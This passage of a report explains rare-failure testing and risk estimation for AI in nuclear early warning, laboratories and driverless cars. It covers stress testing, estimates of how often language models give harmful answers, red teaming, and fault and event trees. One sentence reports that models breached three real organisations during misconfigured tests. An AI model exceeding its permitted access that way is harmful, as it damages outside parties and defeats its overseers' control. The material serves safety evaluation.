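The tester estimates the probability of a false alarm by adding up the weights of the simulations that produced one and dividing by the total number of simulations. In a typical run of 540 simulations, about 270 would produce a false alarm, with an average weight of two in a million. Their weights would add up to 0.00054, and dividing by 540 would give an estimate of one in a million. The typical error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million plain simulations.

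This works only if the tester knows where the failures are and how the noise behaves. If noise below −4.753 also caused a false alarm, the true rate would be two in a million, but the 540 simulations would almost certainly not include such a reading, so the tester would report half the true rate with an apparently small error. If the real noise varied just 10 per cent more than the tester assumed, false alarms would be almost eight times as common.

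### Hostile traffic for a driverless car

Most real systems face many disturbances at once, which makes it much harder to choose a good test distribution. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to choose a test distribution for driverless cars. American drivers crash about twice per million miles on average, so showing that a driverless car is as safe could take hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic.

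The AI system controlled simulated cars around the car under test. These cars drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them was more likely than a real driver to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The researchers weighted each test drive by dividing the probability that real drivers would make each move by its probability in the test, then multiplying the ratios.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate with a margin of error of 30 per cent, compared with 190 million tests in ordinary traffic. The car crashed in 0.32 per cent of the hostile tests, about 20,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from the hostile tests agreed with the estimate from ordinary traffic. This is strong evidence for the method because the team checked it against more than 230 million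 simulated ordinary drives.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and fed its software virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same margin of error that ordinary testing would have reached in an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs. These results are harder to confirm because millions of runs on a physical track aren't feasible.

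The team also found that a different way of training the AI system caused more crashes but underestimated the car's true crash rate. A tester who judged the training methods by how many failures they produced would have chosen the one that gave the less accurate estimate.

The experiments varied the other cars' movements and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so the estimates leave out crashes that fog or ice might cause. The experiments also relied on large records of how people drive, and no such records exist for nuclear attacks.

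### Searching for the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method works like a game that a search algorithm plays against the system:

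1. The algorithm chooses disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and a simulator calculates what happens.
2. The run earns points if it ends in a failure and loses points according to how far it was from one. It also scores better if each step was likely.
3. The algorithm uses the scores to choose the next set of disturbances, and repeats this thousands of times.

The simulator contains detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm chooses the starting values for the simulator's random-number generators instead of controlling all of these models directly. The algorithm can therefore test software whose internal workings are hidden.

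Two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically counted as a near collision. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison, plain random simulation with the same computing time found none. The aircraft began in positions likely to bring them together and the algorithm then chose awkward manoeuvres, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate.

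The individual examples were more useful than the count. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds it took a pilot to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, the software coordinated each pair separately and told all three to climb at the same rate. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

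Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and its predecessor, TCAS, handled well. They found ten out of 2,700 starting positions. When they reversed the comparison, they found 22 in which only TCAS failed. This kind of search would suit updates to an AI model, because a new version can be better on average and still fail where the old one worked.

A search that finds no failures does little to show that a system is safe, since the algorithm may have missed a failure or the simulator may not include its cause. The simulator can also make failures look more likely than they are. Some of the near collisions required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. The simulator left out ACAS X's earlier warnings about nearby traffic, which would make real pilots less likely to manoeuvre this way.

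### Rare outputs of small language models

Language models are harder to test this way because a small change in wording can change the output abruptly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem on models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than those behind chatbots. They generated random text of a given kind, such as Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often a model would predict a particular word fragment next.

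The fragments had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with more than four billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Their importance sampling methods shifted the random text towards inputs that favoured the target fragment and reweighted the results. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and extends it to rarer values, without searching for an input that produces the fragment.

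Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation. Both beat plain sampling, although the simplest form of extrapolation did so only barely. The comparison was more favorable to the methods than real use would be. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other fragments.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those true probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and an estimation method called splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a model's internal state has a one in ten chance of reaching each of six levels from the one below. The chance of reaching the top is then one in a million, but the tester never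 has to estimate anything rarer than one in ten.

The newer method was less biased than the best earlier form of extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as good on the two-layer model. However, the earlier method tended to overestimate, which is the safer mistake when the failure would be catastrophic.

Both studies looked at a single word fragment, which software can easily recognise. A dangerous instruction to a laboratory robot could take many forms, and someone would have to decide whether each one was wrong.

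### From a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size commercial models. A model asked the same question many times may fail only occasionally, so each prompt has its own probability of failure. The researchers measured this probability for each prompt in a small test set, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

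In their formula, the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's failure probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. In this invented example, it falls by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt | How the tester gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measurement |
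| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Most of the tests concerned misuse, using requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, but the same statistics could apply to unintended errors. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

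The average miss was much larger, at about a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent missed by more than a thousandfold on average. In absolute terms, the errors averaged under two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. But the difference between one failure in a million and one in a thousand matters a great deal for a system that answers millions of questions.

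Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they drew both sets from the same source. Their method could help an agency use tests on 1,000 routine intelligence summaries to forecast failures in a million, but it would not account for the different questions that analysts ask in a crisis.

Measuring the failure probability of each prompt also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions. One of them, Phi-4, gave a harmful answer to 1 per cent of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 27 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times. Importance sampling made it possible to estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for hallucinations.

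The same study found that rewording a question, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So even a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor predictor for another. Testers of a military or laboratory assistant would need many versions of each question, preferably written by the assistant's intended users.

The most recent of these methods is for measuring how much a fix has helped. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model that sometimes writes insecure code for comparing passwords. After developers train it to stop, 2,000 test runs typically show no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, and the test can't show whether the training helped at all.

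One method estimates how often a model fails after extra training by comparing the model before and after that training. It reverses and exaggerates the difference until the failure is common, then extrapolates back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

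The method requires the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to every possible next word fragment. A developer has these, but a laboratory or armed force that rents a commercial model usually does not. Reichherzer and colleagues also estimate failure rates only for chosen prompts and for a failure that software can recognise, so the method would not discover a new kind of mistake.

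### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input in a range at once. Take an invented network that rates events by heat and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 1. It has two internal units, A and B:

A = max(0, 2 × heat + speed − 0.5)

B = max(0, speed − heat)

score = A + 2 × B

Suppose engineers want to prove that the network never raises an alarm when heat is at most 0.3 and speed is at most 0.2. For all of the infinitely many combinations of readings in that range, A is at most 0.3 and B is at most 0.2, so the score is at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7.

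The true maximum is only 0.4, because A and B never reach their highest values together. The rough limit is good enough here, but in a network with many layers the overestimate grows until the limit is useless. Exact methods avoid this by considering each unit's zero and positive cases separately. With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although software can rule out most of them quickly.

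In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks of 300 units that researchers had built for a drone version of ACAS X. They proved, for example, that some of the networks would never advise certain turns in specified situations. Their software also found an input that violated another requirement, which engineers can use to fix the problem.

Such a proof shows only that the network meets the stated requirement. It doesn't show that the sensor readings are correct or that the engineers chose the right range. Lee and colleagues note that formal methods scale badly, so engineers often simplify the system or verify only part of it. Because large language models have billions of parameters, current methods can answer only very narrow questions about them.

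A proof also requires someone to state precisely what must never happen, and larger computers would not remove that obstacle. A rule such as "Never give a wrong instruction for killing a virus" isn't expressed in terms of the numbers in a network, as a proof would require. Engineers also can't prove the absence of a hazard they haven't thought of. In 1980, a faulty chip altered NORAD's messages after the analysis stage, and a proof that the analysis software worked correctly would not have covered that chip.

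### Expert attack and deliberate faults

People can look for failures that no simulator includes. In a structured attack by experts, often called red teaming, organisers define the harm, give the experts a fixed amount of time and access, and record every attempt, including failed ones. Developers then fix what the experts found, and a new team tries again. The DNA-screening test by Wittmann and colleagues followed much of this pattern.

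The number of failures a team finds depends on its skill and effort, so it is not a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that searching hard can also produce odd cases that would never come up by accident. A team looking for malfunctions should therefore spend much of its time on ordinary mistakes, such as a tired analyst's ambiguous question or a spreadsheet with two columns swapped. Former duty officers and laboratory technicians may be better at this than computer-security experts.

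Fault injection tests the people and safeguards around a system. During an exercise, testers disconnect a sensor, delay a message or replace a correct summary with a false one, then record whether anyone notices the fault. The results can be used to estimate how often the remaining safeguards fail once something has gone wrong, which NORAD's alarm records could not be used to estimate. If officers caught 27 of 30 false summaries, for example, their true success rate would probably be between 73 and 98 per cent.

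The results can be much worse than managers expect. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Routine operations would rarely have revealed this, because so few passengers carry such things.

Frequent tests can also make people look more reliable than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Officers who expect a false summary in every exercise will probably catch more of them than officers who have not seen one for a year.

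Fault injection is dangerous if the fault reaches a live system, as NORAD's exercise data did in November 1979. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Testers must therefore check that a test is isolated before starting it.

### Testing an early-warning classifier

Suppose an armed force wants to test a small machine-learning classifier that decides whether a satellite has detected a missile launch. Its engineers could use old recordings of harmless events to measure how cloud, sunlight and sensor noise vary. They could then use importance sampling to estimate how often these known disturbances cause false alarms, without running billions of simulations.

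Adaptive stress testing could search for combinations that the recordings don't contain. It might have found the alignment of sun and satellite that probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but only if the simulator included their positions and varied the sunlight accordingly.

Engineers could also adapt the comparison of ACAS X and TCAS to look for conditions in which two systems fail together. The search would give a high score to harmless events that trigger false alarms in both the satellite classifier and the software that reads the radars. Finding even a few such events that are likely to occur would be a strong reason not to treat one system's alarm as independent confirmation of the other's.

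Finding missed attacks requires a separate search for missile trajectories that the classifier fails to recognise. This search could find useful examples, but any estimate of their probability would be close to guesswork, because nobody knows how likely an enemy is to choose a particular trajectory. If the classifier is small enough, engineers could also prove that it meets simple requirements, such as never producing an alarm when a disconnected sensor sends only zeros.

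Testing whether officers use the classifier well would require a separate exercise. On isolated equipment, testers could send officers a confident alarm while the direct feeds from the satellites and radars show no missiles, then measure how long the officers take to notice the contradiction. Some exercises should include a correct alarm, or the officers may learn to dismiss every alarm.

### Testing a laboratory with harmless organisms

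An AI-directed laboratory can rehearse dangerous work by using organisms that don't infect people. A common choice is MS2, a virus that infects only bacteria. To test sterilisers, hospitals and laboratories already use heat-resistant spores of *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, a harmless bacterium. If the spores still grow after treatment, the steriliser has not worked.

The invented case of the reversed rack would make a good test. Staff would load MS2 into coded tubes, turn some racks around and let the AI system treat the tubes, test them for live virus and handle their release. Other staff would then test the released tubes without using the system's records, which would contain the same error.

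The laboratory could combine this with importance sampling. Suppose its records show that someone loads one rack in 10,000 backwards, and that testers do it on purpose in one run in ten. Each failure that results has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001. If live virus gets through in five of the 100 reversed runs in a test of 1,000, the estimated rate is:

5 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000005, or five per million runs

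In ordinary operation, the laboratory would see one such failure in about 200,000 runs on average. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five failures. The true rate could plausibly be between about two and 11 per million runs, and that range assumes that the figure of one reversed rack in 10,000 is right. The estimate also covers only reversed racks.

Testing combinations of faults takes far more work. A list of 20 possible faults contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A robot could test all the pairs, but the laboratory would have to choose which larger groups to test, perhaps with a search like the one for near collisions.

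Using MS2 as the stand-in organism also limits what the test can show. MS2 would reveal a reversed rack as well as any pathogen would, but it may respond differently to heat or disinfectant, and it can't show whether a leak would infect anyone. An AI agent that reads "MS2" in its records might also choose looser precautions than it would for a dangerous virus, and so might the staff. Code names would help with the agent, but the staff will usually know that they aren't handling a dangerous virus.

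## Estimating accident probability with fault trees and event trees

Testers can estimate how often a laboratory robot mishandles a rack by rehearsing with a harmless virus, and how often officers fail to recognize a false alarm by staging one. A catastrophe would usually need several such failures in a row, and testers cannot wait for the whole sequence to happen. Engineers therefore split the accident into steps, estimate each step's probability and combine the estimates in a diagram. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can be wrong by orders of magnitude if two steps share a weakness or the diagram omits a step.

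### Working backwards and forwards

A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study how the launch-control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile might fail. Junctions called gates connect the faults. At an AND gate, every fault must occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate, any one fault is sufficient, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small.

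Suppose, with invented figures, that live virus can leave a laboratory in its waste in two ways. Either the steriliser fails (one load in 1,000) and the test that should reveal this fails too (one time in 100), or a worker sends out a load that never went through the steriliser (one load in 20,000). The probability for each load is:

(0.001 × 0.01) + 0.00005 = 0.00006, or six in 100,000

The worker's mistake accounts for five-sixths of the total, so a better steriliser would hardly help. Analysts call each route a minimal cut set, a group of faults that is just enough to cause the accident. They usually look first for sets with one member, like the worker's mistake.

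An event tree works forward from one initiating fault through the success or failure of each safeguard. Analysts often combine event trees with fault trees, using a fault tree to estimate how often each safeguard in the event tree fails.

Both methods became prominent with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of both diagrams to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. In 1978 a review group praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

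Two months later, a minor fault at Three Mile Island led to an accident after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimates of total risk, because it had placed accidents of this kind above the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most.

### A numerical limit for accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to use this approach. Several of these states have promised that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise is not a measure of how likely an accident is. Saltini and Pan suggest that states also agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Each state would then use event trees and similar methods to check that its own mix of AI, older software and people stays below the limit.

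Civil nuclear regulators call this a performance-based rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates it with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by either a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 the commission set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. Saltini and Pan's example limit is ten times stricter and applies to a much worse accident. American warhead designers already work to numerical limits on accidental detonation.

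A numerical limit would cover old systems as well as new ones, and a state could not meet it just by adding a human operator who may be too tired to catch errors. A reactor's owner has to show its analysis to a regulator, who can inspect the plant, but a state is unlikely to show an enemy the weak points of its warning system. Saltini and Pan argue that rules about particular technologies are hard to verify because software is intangible. A probability calculated from secret data would be at least as hard to verify, so the limit seems more useful as a standard that each state applies to itself than as a treaty.

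Saltini and Pan doubt that states can confidently quantify the risk. They note that existing methods deal poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture, which is one reason reactor regulators still require layers of backup safeguards. States might also find that even the lowest risk they can achieve is unacceptable. Saltini and Pan think trying to quantify the risk would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

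They go too far, though, in calling such promises without a numerical limit "little more than an illusion of safety". A person who checks the evidence can make an accident less likely even if nobody can calculate by how much.

### An event tree for false threat data

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data, but they give no figures, so the numbers below are invented. False data arise once in ten years and face three safeguards: an automatic comparison with another warning system, a review of the evidence by duty officers, and the national leader's decision whether to launch. Each safeguard misses one error in 100.

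| Step | Chance of failure if independent | Frequency so far | Chance of failure if officers use the same AI output | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False threat data appear | – | 1 in 10 a year | – | 1 in 10 a year |
| The automatic check misses them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The officers miss them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The leader launches | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

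With independent safeguards, the system just meets the limit of one in 10 million. In the other case, the officers think they are examining the evidence, but their display relies on the same AI output as the automatic check. They therefore miss half of the errors that the check missed, which makes an accidental launch 50 times as likely. If the leader also relied on that output and acted on half of the errors that reached him, the risk would rise to one in 4,000 a year.

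Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose the officers missed half of the errors that got past the automatic check but only 0.5 per cent of the errors it caught. They would still miss about 1 per cent of all errors, the same as in the independent case. To detect the problem, testers would have to give the officers errors that had already got past the check. Finding 100 of these would require running about 10,000 false reports through the software. This is feasible, but reports that testers invent may not resemble the errors an AI system makes.

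The tree also shows which repairs would reduce the risk most. Halving the frequency of false data would only halve the risk, while giving the officers a separate feed from the satellites and radars could reduce it up to 50-fold. The combined risk from all initiating faults would still have to stay within the limit. Twenty kinds of fault, each with a risk of one in 10 million a year, would add up to a risk of one in 500,000 a year.

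A common-cause failure occurred at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, shortly before the Reactor Safety Study came out. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. To account for such failures, analysts now often include a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures in which its backup fails from the same cause. For duplicate hardware they commonly use 10 per cent or less. The invented tree uses 50 per cent, and the figure can be even higher for software.

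### Programs that failed on the same inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment that contradicted this assumption. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program, based on a problem from an aerospace company, read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

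Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

One program failed on 323 inputs. Another, written by a student at the other university, failed on all of those and 613 more. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common. Many other pairs never failed together, so an average estimate of dependence would have been far too low for some pairs and too high for others.

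The shared mistakes came mostly from misunderstanding the mathematics. To test whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

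The experiment has limits as evidence about warning systems. Each program produced 241 results per case, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of them was wrong, even if the final launch decision was right. Two programs that failed together might also have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have revealed. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and all worked on the same problem. Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the findings, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting the work. The two had originally concluded only that extra versions may help, but less than a calculation assuming independence would suggest.

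N-version programming has become popular again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are now experimenting with many programs written from a single specification. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes, and several programs from one language model may well share more. A low beta factor in an event tree therefore needs support from tests of those programs together.

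### A model of war by mistake

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the probability that the United States or Russia would launch because its leaders wrongly believed they were under attack. In the paper's fault tree, such a launch happens only if there is a false alarm, the alarm is raised to the highest level of warning, and leaders decide to launch. The alarm could come from an ordinary sensor or computer error, or from a nuclear terrorist attack mistaken for an attack by the other state. During a crisis, a minor alarm that officers failed to explain in time could be enough.

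Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they occur randomly at a constant average rate. If the rate is x per year, the probability of at least one false alarm in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). To find the rate of mistaken launches, they multiplied the rate of false alarms by the probability of each further step toward launch.

They had no precise values for these inputs, so they gave each one a range. For the rate of ordinary alarms they used American counts from 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis has between no chance and a 6 per cent chance of starting in any year, most likely 2 per cent, and lasts 13 to 30 days. A computer drew a value for each input from its range, calculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The preprint of the paper gives these results:

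| Annual probability of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch in calm times or a crisis | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90 per cent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom, and the median is about 90,000 times Saltini and Pan's suggested limit. Either the model's estimates are much too high, or the forces that existed before modern AI were already far above the limit. In the second case, restricting AI would not be enough to meet it.

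The weakest input is probably the chance that a leader would launch after the most serious kind of false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one such alarm, in 1995, when Russian forces mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile and President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. For events that had never happened, they first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the record. With one alarm and no launch, this gives an average probability of one in three. Someone who thought leaders were very reluctant to launch would choose a much lower figure, and the record could not prove either figure wrong.

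When false alarms become rarer, the same method gives each remaining alarm a higher chance of promotion to the top level, which cancels part of the benefit. Officers might take rare alarms more seriously, but the model's estimate rises because it is based on fewer past alarms, rather than on evidence about officers.

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against 37 years without an inadvertent war. That record would rule out only a constant risk above about 8 per cent a year, so the test is very easy to pass. They also noted that the engineer Martin Hellman had estimated a risk of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes. The two methods differ, but Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the chance of a crisis from Hellman, so the agreement between the results is only partly independent.

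The model does not include AI, but one of its formulas helps to show what AI might change. The chance that officers have still not explained a minor alarm when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time they need. If they have ten minutes and need five on average, the chance is about 14 per cent. Software that cut the average to two and a half minutes would reduce the chance to about 2 per cent. If planners then also halved the time available, the chance would return to about 14 per cent.

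The most useful results are the comparisons. In the model, moving both sides' missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and making the move credible, reduced the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Keeping both forces on lower alert half the time reduced it from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. These comparisons also depend on the model, but an error that inflated all three figures equally would not change their order.

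In a 2016 paper for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk. A secret method may exist, but outsiders have little official work to compare with Barrett's.

### Two assessments of one laboratory

The estimates for one proposed laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, varied even more than those from Barrett's model. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases there, including some that can kill people. Congress withheld construction money until the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the department's risk assessment.

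The 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found "several major shortcomings" in the assessment. The reviewers thought the true risks and costs could be significantly higher, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010).

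Two years later the department produced a new assessment, which covered 142 possible events, including tornadoes and earthquakes. It put the probability of an accidental release at 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or about one in 46,000 a year. The earlier figure, which was for outbreaks, works out at about one in 40 a year, more than 1,000 times higher. Releases should be more common than outbreaks, since a release need not infect any animals, so the difference in what was measured makes the gap harder to explain.

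Some of the difference may have been real, because the laboratory's design had improved. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) also considered the new methods much better and more transparent, but found that the analysts had used "questionable and inappropriate assumptions" to estimate how often virus would escape and how much. It objected in particular to very low rates of human error and to how the analysts had handled dependence between failures. Both problems could make a release look far too unlikely, as the shared AI output does in the invented event tree.

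Experience at other laboratories also casts doubt on the estimate. If 40 laboratories worldwide each had a one in 46,000 chance of a release per year, there would be about one release among them every 1,150 years. Yet foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in 2007. The Kansas laboratory may be far safer than Pirbright, which had damaged drains, but the assessment needed strong evidence for such a large difference.

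### Missing rates, unknown paths and changing models

Someone building a fault tree for a reactor can look up how often a type of valve fails. No such records exist for a language model that summarises missile warnings, so analysts often have to rely on expert estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask each expert for a most likely value and a range, then combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. They developed the method mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks and acknowledge that too little data exists to check its results properly.

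Murray and colleagues also use language models as substitutes for scarce experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular because the tool estimating the risk has the same design as the systems it assesses. The two might share a blind spot, which would be another common-cause failure.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing partly on a workshop with 22 specialists, write mostly about deliberate misuse and loss of control over AI, but several of the problems they describe apply equally to malfunction. Traditional methods rely on analysts being able to list in advance the main ways a system will fail. General-purpose AI is used in too many settings for that, and errors can go unnoticed in fluent answers. If a fault tree or event tree leaves out some paths to an accident, it gives only a lower bound on the total risk.

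Adding more steps to the diagram may not improve the estimate. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that could depend on each other, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that all the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can then create a false impression of accuracy.

The system may also change before analysts finish the tree. A beta factor describes how a particular AI model and group of officers fail together, so it may no longer be accurate once either changes. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for deploying new models, an assessment that took six months would be out of date by the time it was finished. Analysts could redo it for each version, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that the field has the resources to do so.

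### Whether a poor number is better than none

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for at least some quantification in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Numbers let people compare dangers, find the step where a repair would help most and see where experts disagree. A prediction that accidents will rise tenfold is also much easier to disprove than a prediction of a "significant" rise. Estimating the probability can also uncover paths to nuclear use that people would otherwise overlook (Hellman, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*), even if the final number is wrong.

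Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. For example, after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put it nearer one in 100. Over the whole program, two of 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The managers' figure was worse than no figure, because it made an experimental vehicle look as safe as an airliner.

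A limit would increase the temptation to produce such a figure. A department has a reason to choose optimistic assumptions if it is allowed to build its laboratory or switch on its software only when the estimate falls below one in 10 million. Independent reviewers can catch some of these assumptions, as they did in Kansas, but they would need access to secret data to do the same for nuclear command.

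An unreliable probability estimate is therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for declaring one safe. Analysts should still repeat the calculation with different assumptions about how failures depend on one another, to check whether the same design ranks best. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest using several models and checking whether they agree on which measures help most.

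An estimate above the limit is also easier to trust than one below it. If the known paths already add up to one in 200,000 a year, any path the analysts missed can only raise the total. An estimate of one in 10 million is much weaker evidence, because one missed path with a risk of one in a million would make the true figure 11 times the estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate is.

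## Engineering practices that reduce the risk

American warhead designers have worked to both a numerical limit and fixed design rules since 1968. Their methods are a good source of ideas for AI because the designers had to guard against failures too rare to measure. But these methods mainly stop a weapon from acting without an order, and do little to stop a leader from giving an order because of a false report.

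### Nuclear surety

In 1968 the Pentagon official Carl Walske set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion for new warheads. The chance had to be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and transport, and below one in a million in an accident, such as a fire or plane crash. The US military has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one warhead that only just met the accident limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion across all 32 would have been about one in 31,000.

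No one can burn millions of warheads to check such a limit, so engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, made safety depend on a few simple parts whose behaviour they could predict from physics. A strong link is a switch that isolates the detonation circuits until it receives a long, specific pattern of pulses. A sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds has nearly 17 million possible patterns, so stray current is very unlikely to produce the right one. Another strong link may respond only to the forces of flight. A weak link is a part the warhead cannot explode without, such as a capacitor, and engineers design it to fail in a fire before the strong links do.

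An accident in January 1961 shows why engineers wanted more than one barrier. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A Sandia supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

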